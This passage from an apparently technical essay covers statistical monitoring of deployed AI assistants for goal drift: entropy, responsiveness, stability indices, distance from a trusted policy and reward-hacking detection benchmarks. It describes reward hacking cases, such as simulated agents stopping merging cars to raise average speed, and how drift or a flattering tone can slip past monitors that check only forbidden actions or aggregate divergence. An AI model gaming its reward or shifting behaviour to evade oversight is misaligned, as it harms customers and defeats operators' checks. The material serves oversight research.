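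Entropy can also be slow to fall. When the share of discounts rises from 20% to 30%, entropy falls only from 2.23 to 2.20 bits. At 40%, it is 2.10 bits. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule that explains this. Training lowers entropy when it favours an already common action and raises it when it favours a rare one. Discounts are at first slightly too rare for favouring them to lower entropy, so entropy rises slightly until they reach 21%.

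Similar drift in a different assistant could increase variety. Suppose 80% of its resolutions are repairs and the other four types make up 5% each. If discounts then grow to 40% and the rest shrink in proportion, entropy rises from 1.12 to 1.50 bits, so an alarm for narrowing would not go off. Nor would it go off if discounts and refunds swapped shares, because entropy doesn't depend on which behaviour has which share. To detect a swap, operators have to measure the distance between current behaviour and the reference behaviour.

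With only five resolutions, a chart of their shares is more useful than the entropy. Entropy is more useful when there are too many categories to watch separately, such as hundreds of pairs of tool calls.

### Responsiveness to the case

An assistant can keep all its variety and still stop paying attention to what customers need. Overall entropy has two parts:

$$H(A) = H(A \mid X) + I(A;X)$$

The first part, $H(A \mid X)$, is the randomness that remains in the assistant's actions once the case type is known, averaged over case types. The second part, $I(A;X)$, is the mutual information between case type and action. It measures responsiveness, or how much knowing the case type helps you predict what the assistant will do.

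In a simplified, hypothetical example, an assistant serves two equally common kinds of customer. Some have a product that doesn't work, and others have a scratched product. The assistant offers each customer either a repair or a discount.

| Constructed assistant | Repairs for broken products | Repairs for scratched products | Overall entropy | Randomness within a case | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
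| At the start | 90% | 10% | 1.00 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Same mix for everyone | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bit | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Fully consistent | 100% | 0% | 1.00 bit | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Tuned towards discounts | 60% | 2% | 0.89 bits | 0.55 | 0.34 |

In the second row, the assistant no longer distinguishes between the two groups. Half the customers with a broken product now get a discount. Repairs and discounts are as common overall as before, so overall entropy stays at 1 bit, but responsiveness falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

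*RAGEN-2* (2026) describes a similar failure, "template collapse", in the reasoning that language-model agents write during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The reasoning for one input can vary a lot between attempts and still be boilerplate that would fit any other input. Across the paper's experiments, mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning depends on the input, correlated with task performance significantly more strongly than entropy, which measures how much the reasoning varies for the same input. This evidence comes from training, so it only indirectly supports measuring responsiveness in deployed systems.

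The third row could be ordinary improvement. The assistant now repairs every broken product and discounts every scratched one, so its choices are no longer random and its responsiveness to the product's condition has risen to the maximum. An operator who measured only randomness would see it collapse and miss the rise in responsiveness.

The last row multiplies the odds of a discount by the earlier factor of 6 for both groups. Overall entropy falls by about a tenth, but responsiveness falls by more than a third. Customers with scratched products are barely affected, since nearly all of them were already getting a discount. Customers with broken products are harmed more, because the share who get a repair drops from 90% to 60%.

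Responsiveness depends on the mix of cases as well as on the assistant. If a bad batch of kettles means that 90% of customers have a broken product, responsiveness falls from 0.53 to 0.21 bits, even though the assistant treats each group as it did at the start. Operators can remove this effect of input shift by giving each case type the weight it had in the reference period.

The labeller should also assign the case type from the customer's message alone. If it reads the whole conversation, it may classify a case as a complaint about price because the assistant offered a discount. The assistant's actions would then appear to match the cases even if it paid little attention to what customers wrote.

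### Measuring variety in free text

Operators can calculate entropy for free text once they have grouped the replies, for example into the embedding clusters described earlier. They can also group replies by meaning. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) had a model answer the same question several times. They grouped two answers together if each implied the other, then calculated the entropy of the groups. They were looking for high entropy, which suggests that a model is making its answers up, but the same calculation can reveal unusually low entropy.

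Repeating a fixed set of questions also keeps the cases constant. If the retailer gives each new version the same 100 archived complaints, 20 times each, it can measure how much the replies to one complaint vary without input shift affecting the result.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), avoids clusters. It starts from a table $K$ of the similarity between every pair of $n$ replies, on a scale where identical replies have a similarity of 1. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

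$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The score is the effective number of distinct replies in a set of $n$ replies. It is 1 if all the replies are the same and $n$ if they have nothing in common. For two replies with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is about 1.4.

The score is only as reliable as the measure of similarity, and embeddings can reflect topic more than action, as they can in clustering. A dispute over how uniform language models are shows how much the choice of measure can matter.

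*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In its main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. According to the paper, the answers formed just two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and reanalysed answers shared by the original authors.

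The new answers were again concentrated, but all three clustering methods found more than the two clusters reported earlier. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. The other images formed a long tail of rarer ones.

Some models offered several metaphors in one answer. The effective number of images was 6.2 when all of these were counted, but 1.9 among answers that committed to one metaphor. A support assistant that starts listing three options in every reply could similarly raise its measured variety without treating anyone differently.

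Schaeffer and colleagues also criticise the comparison used in *Artificial Hivemind*. The paper counted two answers as convergent if their similarity passed a threshold such as 0.8, and it compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests. Unrelated answers share neither topic nor format, so almost any two answers to one request seem similar by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with between 20% and 32% of pairs passing 0.8. The Vendi score counts two answers with a similarity of 0.7 as only about 1.5 answers.

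Some uniformity remains under this stricter test. The original paper's pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't settle the question, partly because nobody collected human answers for comparison. The study used laboratory prompts and didn't follow any model over time, so neither paper shows that a deployed system has narrowed. A new assistant may already repeat itself on its first day, so only a comparison with the reference behaviour can show that it has become more uniform since.

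Operators who run their own model can measure its entropy more directly, from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token, but an average over all tokens can hide the changes that matter. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) compared a model on 2,048 tokens of mathematical text before and after training. Half of the total change occurred on just 5% of the tokens, mostly ones where the original model had been unsure. If support replies behave similarly, a shift from repairs to discounts may change a few decisive words and leave the rest of each reply almost the same. Measuring the entropy of decisions therefore makes more sense than measuring the entropy of words.

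### How small samples distort the figures

Entropy calculated from a sample is usually too low, because rare behaviours may not turn up in it at all. For $K$ possible behaviours and $N$ independent samples, the shortfall is roughly

$$\frac{K-1}{2N} \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. With 500 clusters and 1,000 samples, the entropy estimate is about 0.25 nats (0.36 bits) too low, which makes the effective number of behaviours more than a fifth too small.

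This error matters because it changes with the sample size. If the retailer clustered 2,000 replies in one month and 1,000 in the next, the estimated entropy would fall by about 0.18 bits with no change in the assistant's behaviour. For the five resolutions and 10,000 conversations a week, the error is only about 0.0003 bits, so the problem mainly affects free text and long sequences of tool calls.

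The simplest remedy is to draw the same number of replies from every period. Operators can also add the missing amount back, but this requires them to know $K$, and when many behaviours are rare, a sample will not contain them all. Merging small clusters reduces the error but loses some detail. To test whether a fall in entropy is larger than chance would produce, operators can pool the replies from two periods, randomly split them into two groups many times, and record the difference in entropy each time. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the random ones, sampling error probably doesn't explain it.

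Estimated responsiveness has the opposite error, because small samples contain accidental links between cases and actions. With $K_X$ case types and $K_A$ actions, it is too high by roughly

$$\frac{(K_X-1)(K_A-1)}{2N} \text{ nats}$$

With 20 case types, five resolutions and 500 conversations, the error is 0.11 bits, so an assistant that completely ignored the case would still appear to respond to it a little. With 10,000 conversations, the error falls to about 0.005 bits.

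### Narrowing that comes with learning

The main objection to using narrowing as a warning sign of goal drift is that good training also narrows behaviour. As a system learns which actions work, it tends to try others less often.

Cui and colleagues measured this in 11 open language models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. They trained the models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems with answers that a program could check, and they used no penalty for leaving the starting policy. Entropy fell sharply at the start and continued towards zero, while performance on test problems rose and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. The researchers fitted the relation

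$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $R$ is performance, $H$ is the average entropy per token in nats, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and set of training data. Since $e^{H}$ is an effective number of choices for the next token, performance rises in a straight line as that number falls. It reaches its ceiling, $b - a$, when only one choice is left. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

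Cui and colleagues don't claim that the relation is universal, because other researchers have seen different patterns with other models and training data. They also chose checkable problems to avoid reward hacking, so $R$ was close to what they wanted. If the reward were a flawed proxy, a similar curve could accompany drift, as in the constructed example, where the effective number of resolutions falls while the rating rises. A fall in entropy is therefore compatible with both learning and goal drift.

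Even useful narrowing can have drawbacks. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to how often they were right. This could matter for an assistant that hands a case to a person when it is unsure, though the paper studied models in training and did not test hand-offs.

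Verma's book is an engineer's account of failed training runs, most on one or a few processors. In the first version of a search agent, entropy per token fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The agent's attempts at each question became nearly identical, and it stopped improving. In a later set of runs with a larger model, entropy fell to between 0.05 and 0.08. Verma initially called this a waste, but withdrew that judgement because one of the runs was still improving on problems it had not trained on. A rule that stopped every low-entropy run would have stopped this winning run too.

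Verma now reads entropy alongside several other measures, including accuracy on unseen problems and the spread of rewards. In his training method, the model makes several attempts at each problem and learns from the differences between their scores. If every attempt scores the same, the spread is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A spread of zero is ambiguous too, because the attempts may all have failed or all have succeeded. As a starting point, he suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. He also warns against comparing entropy levels between different tasks, so that limit can't simply be reused for a support desk.

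In four failed versions of the search agent, the earliest warning was a sharp rise in the number of search steps per question, about 15 training steps before the reward fell. This supports the idea that behaviour can change before an outcome metric does, but the agent had become erratic rather than more uniform. The four runs also shared a basic design, and a lead measured in training steps can't be converted into weeks of deployment.

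These findings on entropy and learning concern training, but a deployed model's weights are usually fixed between updates. If its logged behaviour narrows during that time, the cause must be something other than training, such as a change in the cases, instructions or context it is given. If the narrowing begins with a new version, retuning is the more likely cause. Operators can test this by running the old and new versions on the same archived cases.

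Splitting entropy into randomness within each case and responsiveness to differences between cases helps to separate learning from drift. When randomness falls and responsiveness rises, the assistant may simply have become more consistent. When responsiveness falls, the assistant is treating different customers more alike, which deserves a closer look. Neither pattern proves that the assistant has learned or drifted. If a retailer decides to replace every faulty product, whatever the fault, responsiveness will fall because the policy changed. An assistant could also become more responsive to the wrong thing, for instance by learning which customers will settle for a discount and offering it only to them. To tell learning from drift, someone has to check whether a sample of the customers had their problems solved.

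### Low variance as a warning sign in prices

Competition economists use a similar warning sign, low price variation, when they look for price-fixing. *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2006) studied prices before and after the collapse of a bid-rigging conspiracy among suppliers of frozen perch to the US military. After the collapse, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation of prices rose by more than 200%, so the standard deviation relative to the average price became at least three and a half times as large.

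The researchers then looked for groups of petrol stations in Louisville, Kentucky, whose prices varied unusually little between 1996 and 2002, and found none. One known conspiracy and one search that found nothing are not enough to show how often such a screen misses collusion or raises a false alarm.

The usual explanation for steady cartel prices is that members struggle to agree on a new price whenever costs change. Their prices therefore respond less to costs, much as the constructed assistant's resolutions respond less to the case. But honest firms can also have stable prices, because their costs are stable, they have signed long contracts, or a regulator limits what they can charge. Some also avoid frequent changes because relabelling goods is expensive or customers dislike them. An investigator therefore has to check whether prices stayed the same while costs changed, just as the retailer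 has to compare resolutions with cases.

Pricing algorithms can keep prices high without any agreement between people. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs compete on price in a simulated market. Nobody programmed them to collude and they could not communicate, but they regularly learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the higher level.

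Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how pricing software affected competition between German petrol stations. They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it reacted to competitors. Profit margins rose after adoption at stations that had competitors. In markets with only two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This suggests that the software weakened competition, but doesn't show how.

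An owner who looked only at profit would have had no reason to worry in either case. If profit was all the owner wanted, the software hadn't drifted from its goal, though it harmed the buyers. A variance screen might not have helped the buyers much, because software that reacts quickly to rivals can keep margins high even while prices change several times a day.

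## Measuring distance from trusted behaviour

Entropy stays the same when behaviours swap shares, so operators also need a distance measure. It compares current behaviour with the reference behaviour category by category and combines the differences into one number. In the constructed example, the reference is the support assistant's early period and the categories are its five resolutions.

### Three distance measures

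Banks use the population stability index to check whether current loan applicants still resemble the people whose records went into a credit-scoring model. Write $q_i$ for the share of category $i$ in the reference and $p_i$ for its share now. The index is

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so no term is negative and changes in different categories can't cancel out. For the assistant, taking the resolutions in the order of the table,

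$$0.104 + 0.087 + 0.439 + 0.052 + 0.035 = 0.72$$

Discounts contribute about three-fifths of the total. The separate terms are worth keeping, because they show where the change happened.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each set of shares with the average of the two, $m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2$:

$$D_{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

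For the assistant, the two sums are 0.117 and 0.132, so the divergence is about 0.12 bits. The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two periods have no behaviour in common. If someone tosses a coin to pick one of the periods and draws a conversation from it, the divergence is how much information the conversation's resolution gives about which period was picked.

The Hellinger distance also runs from 0 to 1:

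$$D_H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}}$$

The assistant's distance is 0.30. Some papers omit the outer square root and report the squared distance, here 0.09, under the same name.

People without statistical training may find total variation distance easier to grasp. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. For the assistant, the distance is 0.40, so at least 40% of conversations would have to end differently to restore the original mix. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) use this measure alongside the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare repeated answers from language models in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*.

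Unlike the other measures, the stability index becomes infinite when a category is empty. Suppose the assistant stops handing customers to a person and gives them discounts instead. Hand-offs fall from 10% to zero and discounts rise from 20% to 30%. Some versions of the index skip any category that is empty in the current sample, including the one in *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues, 2023). The index is then only 0.04, although customers can no longer reach a person. If the retailer instead avoids the zero by adding half a conversation to the hand-off count for a week of 10,000 conversations, the index is 0.80. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.06 bits and needs no such adjustment.

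All these measures need categories. When free text is hard to sort, or new kinds of reply fall between the existing clusters, a kernel test on embeddings can work better. It uses a function $k$, the kernel, that scores how similar two replies are, and compares the average similarity within each period with the average similarity between them, $\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$, where $x$ and $x'$ are reference replies and $y$ and $y'$ are current ones. The result is zero when the two sets of replies have the same distribution, and with a suitable kernel it rises if the replies cluster more tightly around the same average. A comparison of average embeddings would miss that change. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for supervising self-improving systems, uses a simpler score that might also miss it, the cosine distance between the embeddings of one baseline reply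 and one current reply. However, a kernel test doesn't show what has changed, it reacts to new topics as readily as to new behaviour, and it has no advantage over counting when the categories are just five resolutions.

### The customary cut-offs

By convention, a stability index below 0.10 means little change, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for some investigation, and a value above 0.25 signals a substantial change. Potgieter and colleagues trace these limits, and the index's name, to a 1994 work by Lewis, who gave them in an example without setting up a statistical test. Other sources use different limits. For example, *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper one at 0.2. In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) objects that people apply the limits without considering how often they cause false alarms or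 miss real changes.

The constructed assistant's index of 0.72 is far above all of these limits, but it takes a while to reach them. If weekly retuning multiplies the odds of a discount by the same amount each time, the index passes 0.10 in about week 20, when discounts reach 34%, and 0.25 in about week 31, when they reach 43%. By then the share of problems solved has fallen from 71% to about 64%.

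The same limit on the index can be far too loose for one sample and too strict for another. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that chance alone can produce smaller index values as the sample grows, and usually larger ones as the number of categories rises. For large samples, a rescaled version of the index follows a chi-square distribution, which makes the effect of chance easy to estimate. With five resolutions, a fixed reference and $n$ current conversations, chance pushes the index above roughly $9.5/n$ only 5% of the time.

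For the retailer's 10,000 weekly conversations, that value is about 0.001, a hundredth of the customary limit of 0.10. For 100 conversations about one rare fault, it is 0.095, so the customary limit happens to be about right. With 50 conversations, the index would exceed 0.10 in more than a quarter of weeks even if nothing had changed. Splitting the data by 20 case types and five resolutions makes 100 categories, and with 1,000 conversations the index would then average about 0.10 by chance.

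A significance test alone isn't enough, because in a large sample it flags changes too small to matter. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100,000 customers whose split between men and women moves from 50–50 to 50.5–49.5. A standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%, yet few lenders would care. Potgieter and colleagues instead ask the user to state the largest acceptable change in any one share, then test whether the data show a larger one. This helps the retailer by starting a discussion about how many discounts are too many.

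### What distance and entropy each miss

Three constructed changes show how the measures differ.

| Change | Entropy, in bits | Stability index | Jensen–Shannon, in bits | Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts rise from 20% to 60% | 2.23 to 1.72 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| The same change in reverse | 1.72 to 2.23 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Refunds and hand-offs swap shares | 2.23 to 2.23 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

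In the swap, refunds fall from 30% to 10% and hand-offs rise from 10% to 30%. Customers would notice. The stability index detects the swap, with a value of 0.44, but entropy doesn't change.

The first two rows show the opposite failure. All three distances are symmetric, so they have the same value whichever period comes first and can't be used to distinguish narrowing from widening. Operators can distinguish the two by tracking entropy as well as distance. A large distance with falling entropy means that behaviour has moved and narrowed.

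Every distance can detect only shifts between the categories that operators define. If the retailer counted refunds and hand-offs as one category, the distance would miss the swap. The order of the categories also has no effect, as Tom (2022) points out in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*. That is harmless for resolutions, which have no natural order, but it matters for amounts. If £20 refunds and £500 refunds are equally rare, moving a tenth of all refunds from £10 to £20 gives the same index as moving them from £10 to £500.

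More fundamentally, distance doesn't show what a change means. If the fast-growing row in the constructed table were called "repair" instead of "discount", every distance would be the same. Wang and colleagues criticise the Kullback–Leibler divergence that developers track during training for this reason, calling it "oblivious to the semantic direction" of a shift. The divergence adds up deviations over all tokens and treats them alike, so a model can adopt a flattering tone while adding little to the total. Similarly, if the retailer's assistant began to flatter every customer but kept the same mix of resolutions, its stability index would be zero.

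To add a direction, someone has to say which outcomes are worse. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest tracking the total share of outcomes that people have marked as undesirable, or an expected loss that weights each outcome by how bad it is. The retailer could apply either to its list of case and resolution pairs that staff judged wrong.

Distance can, however, limit how much harm a change could have done. Suppose each resolution keeps its own success rate $R_i$. By a standard inequality, the overall share of problems solved can't have changed by more than

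$$\left|\sum_i p_i R_i - \sum_i q_i R_i\right| \le \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(p_i - q_i)^2}{q_i}$$

$\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the success rates, weighted by the reference shares, and $\chi^2$ is the chi-square divergence, another distance measure. For the assistant, $\chi^2$ is 1.0. Discounts solve 45% of problems and the other resolutions, taken as one group, solve 77.5%, so $\sigma$ is 13 percentage points. The limit is therefore 13 points, equal to the fall in the share of problems solved.

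The example reaches the limit because all the movement was towards the one resolution that solves fewer problems. Most changes of this size would do less harm, and some would do good. An operator can estimate $\sigma$ from a single audit of the reference period. However, the limit no longer holds if a resolution itself gets worse, for example because repairs start to fail.

### Comparing case by case

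Comparing overall shares also fails to separate changes in the system from changes in its cases. The simplified assistant offers repairs to 90% of customers with broken products and 10% of those with scratched ones. If broken products go from half of all cases to 90%, repairs rise from 50% to 82% and the stability index is 0.49, although the assistant treats each group as before. If the assistant instead starts to ignore the product's condition and offers repairs to half of each group, the overall share stays at 50% and the index is zero.

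A case-by-case comparison avoids both errors. It takes the situations that the current system actually met and asks what the trusted policy would have done in each:

$$D = \sum_x P_{\text{now}}(x)\,D_{JS}\big(\pi_{\text{now}}(\cdot \mid x),\ \pi_{\text{trusted}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

With the original assistant as the trusted policy, $D$ is zero for the surge in broken products and 0.15 bits for the assistant that ignores the product's condition.

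To estimate $D$, the retailer would cut off a sample of conversations just before the assistant chose a resolution, then run both versions on each one, say 20 times. The distance for each case is the difference between the two sets of resolutions. Reading the cases with the largest distances should quickly show what kind of customer the new version treats differently. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (2022) uses a similar idea to explain a new policy by finding "diverging states", where the most probable actions of the old and new policies differ and lead to different next states.

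Agents that use tools need a finer comparison. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for tracing how an agent's stored memories alter its behaviour, compares the next action in paired runs by the tool chosen, the arguments given to it and the structure of the planned calls, ignoring differences in wording. It treats a changed action as only half of the evidence and separately scores the effect on security and task completion.

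Two runs of the same system also differ, so the expected distance without drift is above zero. If two identical assistants each repair a random 90% of broken products, they will disagree on 18% of them. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) calculates the error expected from an agent that follows the assumed policy and compares the observed error with it. The retailer can do the same by running the trusted policy twice on the same cases.

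This background can be large for agents that take many steps. *AgentMark* (2026) compared behaviour distributions from repeated runs of the same agent. On a set of tool-use tasks, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.07 at the first step but 0.18 overall. In a simulated household, the corresponding figures were 0.08 and 0.46. Small early differences put the runs in different situations, so their later actions differed too.

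That branching can also make the measured distance too small. Suppose the current assistant opens with "Would you like money off?" and the customer accepts. Given the same transcript, the trusted policy would also arrange the discount. The two versions might differ completely at the first of ten steps and agree on the other nine, so the average distance per step would be only a tenth of the maximum.

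Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prefer to compare policies by their occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. They used this comparison in training to penalise a policy for moving away from a base policy. They prove that a penalty on the chi-square divergence between occupancy measures guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and in their experiments it outperformed a penalty on action distributions in every environment. These results concern preventing drift, and a good training penalty may not be a good detector, but they suggest that operators should record which situations conversations reach as well as what the assistant does at each turn.

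### An early test on simulated agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether case-by-case distance from trusted behaviour could detect reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises a proxy at the expense of the true objective. Their agents were small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning in simulators and bear little resemblance to today's language models, but the study is an unusually direct test of the method. Wang and colleagues use it in their 2026 survey as their example of detection by distance from a trusted baseline.

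To study how flawed rewards go wrong, Pan and colleagues first wrote nine of them in four environments: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights, for instance by penalising harsh acceleration too little. Others replaced the goal with a related quantity, such as average speed instead of commuting time, and others measured speed only near a junction. They trained agents on each flawed reward and scored them on the true one, mainly varying the size of the agent's network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

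In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned a lower true reward. In four of those five, the reward fell suddenly at a particular size, and the agents began to show a different kind of behaviour.

In the clearest example, an agent controlled cars trying to merge onto a motorway from a slip road, and its reward was the average speed of all cars. Agents with smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the main road a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Average speed rose because the cars on the main road, which greatly outnumbered the stopped cars, no longer had to brake. Average commuting time also rose, because the people in the stopped cars were stuck.

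In the COVID-19 simulation, the flawed reward left out the political backlash against restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This scored worse on the true reward because the public resents restrictions when it can see no sign of an outbreak. In the insulin simulation, larger networks cut patients' health risk further but gave more insulin, and the true reward measured the cost to a patient with little money. Many people would prefer the "hacked" policy in both cases, so whether a behaviour counts as drift depends on whose goal the operator takes as the true one.

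In most of the environments, the flawed reward correlated clearly and positively with the true one, even for agents that were exploiting the difference between them, so the proxies did not look bad beforehand. The reward based on average speed at the junction was the only exception. Four of the nine flawed rewards did no measurable harm as networks grew. In Riverraid, agents rewarded for surviving without shooting also scored more points, although a few found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level.

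The sudden changes occurred as networks got larger rather than over time, so the closest parallel for an operator is upgrading to a larger model. A retailer that upgrades its assistant this way could see a new kind of behaviour at once, with no earlier trend to extrapolate.

Pan and colleagues then built Polynomaly, a benchmark for detectors. It has five tasks, each with a trusted policy and 10 to 23 others. One of the researchers labelled each policy as acceptable, problematic or ambiguous according to its true reward, and the team dropped the ambiguous ones. The trusted policy was always a small or medium-sized network with an acceptable reward.

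The detectors ran each unknown policy and, at regular intervals, measured the distance between its action distribution and the trusted policy's in the same situation. They summarised the distances over a whole run by their average or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

The researchers report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector gets 100%, and random guessing gets 50%.

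| Task | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Junction, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Junction, speed instead of commuting time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
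| COVID-19, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The results run from 45.2% to 88.9%, and every detector falls below 60% on at least one task. The averages did little better than chance on the stopped-cars task. The range did better than the averages there and much better on COVID-19, perhaps because the policies differed sharply at a few decisive moments, which an average dilutes, and hardly at all in between. But the range did worse on the other three tasks, so nobody could have known in advance which summary to use.

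With so few policies, the figures are also very uncertain. The first task has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs, and the detector that scored 81.0% put 17 of them in the right order. A detector that scored policies at random would do at least as well about 9% of the time. For the 88.9% result, which is 24 pairs out of 27, that chance is about 3%, but the table has 15 results, so a score this high somewhere in it is more likely to arise by chance. The benchmark shows that distance from a trusted policy isn't reliable across tasks, but it's too small to show which detector is best or what success rate to expect elsewhere.

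The benchmark was also easier than deployment in one respect, since the researchers had removed the borderline policies. AUROC only measures ranking, so an operator who gets a distance of 0.15 bits still has to decide whether that is high enough to act on.

### Newer tests

Later benchmarks have mostly tested other kinds of detectors. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) comes closest to measuring distance from trusted behaviour, because two of its comparison methods learn what normal behaviour looks like. One is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. The researchers trained it on 2,156 episodes that experts had marked as free of reward hacking, and it flags any episode that it reconstructs unusually badly. Like a distance, the reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar behaviour is, but the method has no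 trusted policy to show what should have happened instead.

*RH-Detect* (2026) tests language models that read a record of behaviour and judge whether it contains reward hacking. Three of the models reached an AUROC of about 0.96, although one skipped part of the data. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, reached 0.817 and wrongly flagged 35% of clean records at the standard threshold. These scores are not directly comparable with the much weaker scores of the distance detectors, because the models judge single records, whereas Pan and colleagues' detectors judged whole policies. *RH-Detect* also warns that pooling data from several sources can inflate the score, because a detector gets credit for telling easy positives in one source from easy negatives in another.

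Wang and colleagues describe work on a benchmark called TRACE in which a language model found subtle exploits better when it saw ordinary and suspect records together than when it saw each record alone. Like measuring distance, this method compares behaviour with a reference, but the model compares what the records mean instead of how often each action occurs. The retailer could use both methods, first measuring distance to find the case types that have changed most, then having a model or a person read old and new conversations of those types side by side.

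A theoretical argument in *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) also supports using a distance measure alongside rule checks. If two permitted patterns of behaviour differ, an agent can move from one towards the other by changing the mix between them. Its behaviour can shift by any amount up to the full difference between the two patterns without triggering a monitor that looks only for forbidden actions. The paper illustrates this with a simulation of 300 steps and six kinds of action. A monitor that checks only for forbidden actions would also miss a change in the constructed assistant's behaviour, because each discount is within the retailer's rules.

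### The Agent Stability Index

Operators of complex agents may want a single overall score. *Agent Drift* (Rath, January 2026) proposes one for teams of language-model agents, the Agent Stability Index, which combines twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; stability of reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
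| Tool use | 0.25 | How often the agents call each tool; the order of calls; the parameter values |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Rate of agreement between agents; messages needed to hand over a task; how far each agent keeps to its own kind of task |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in the length of answers; new kinds of error; how often people have to step in |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The index is a weighted sum of the average score in each group of measures. Rath uses the first 20 interactions as the baseline, calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions, and declares drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

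All the results come from Rath's simulations of 847 workflows in office automation, finance and compliance, with agents patterned on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agents with an index below 0.70 completed 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for agents above 0.85. The limitations section refers to data from "enterprise applications", but the methods describe only simulated ones, so the figures reflect the assumptions in the model. Drifting agents also needed human help about three times as often, but this part of the comparison is circular because the rate of human help is one of the twelve measures.

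The threshold of 0.75 has no stated derivation, and it is hard to reach because no measure has a weight above 0.10. If the agents' choice of tools changed completely and that measure dropped from 1 to 0, the index would fall only to 0.92. Even two measures at zero would leave it at 0.80 or more. The baseline is also imprecise. A discount share of 20%, estimated from 20 interactions, has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

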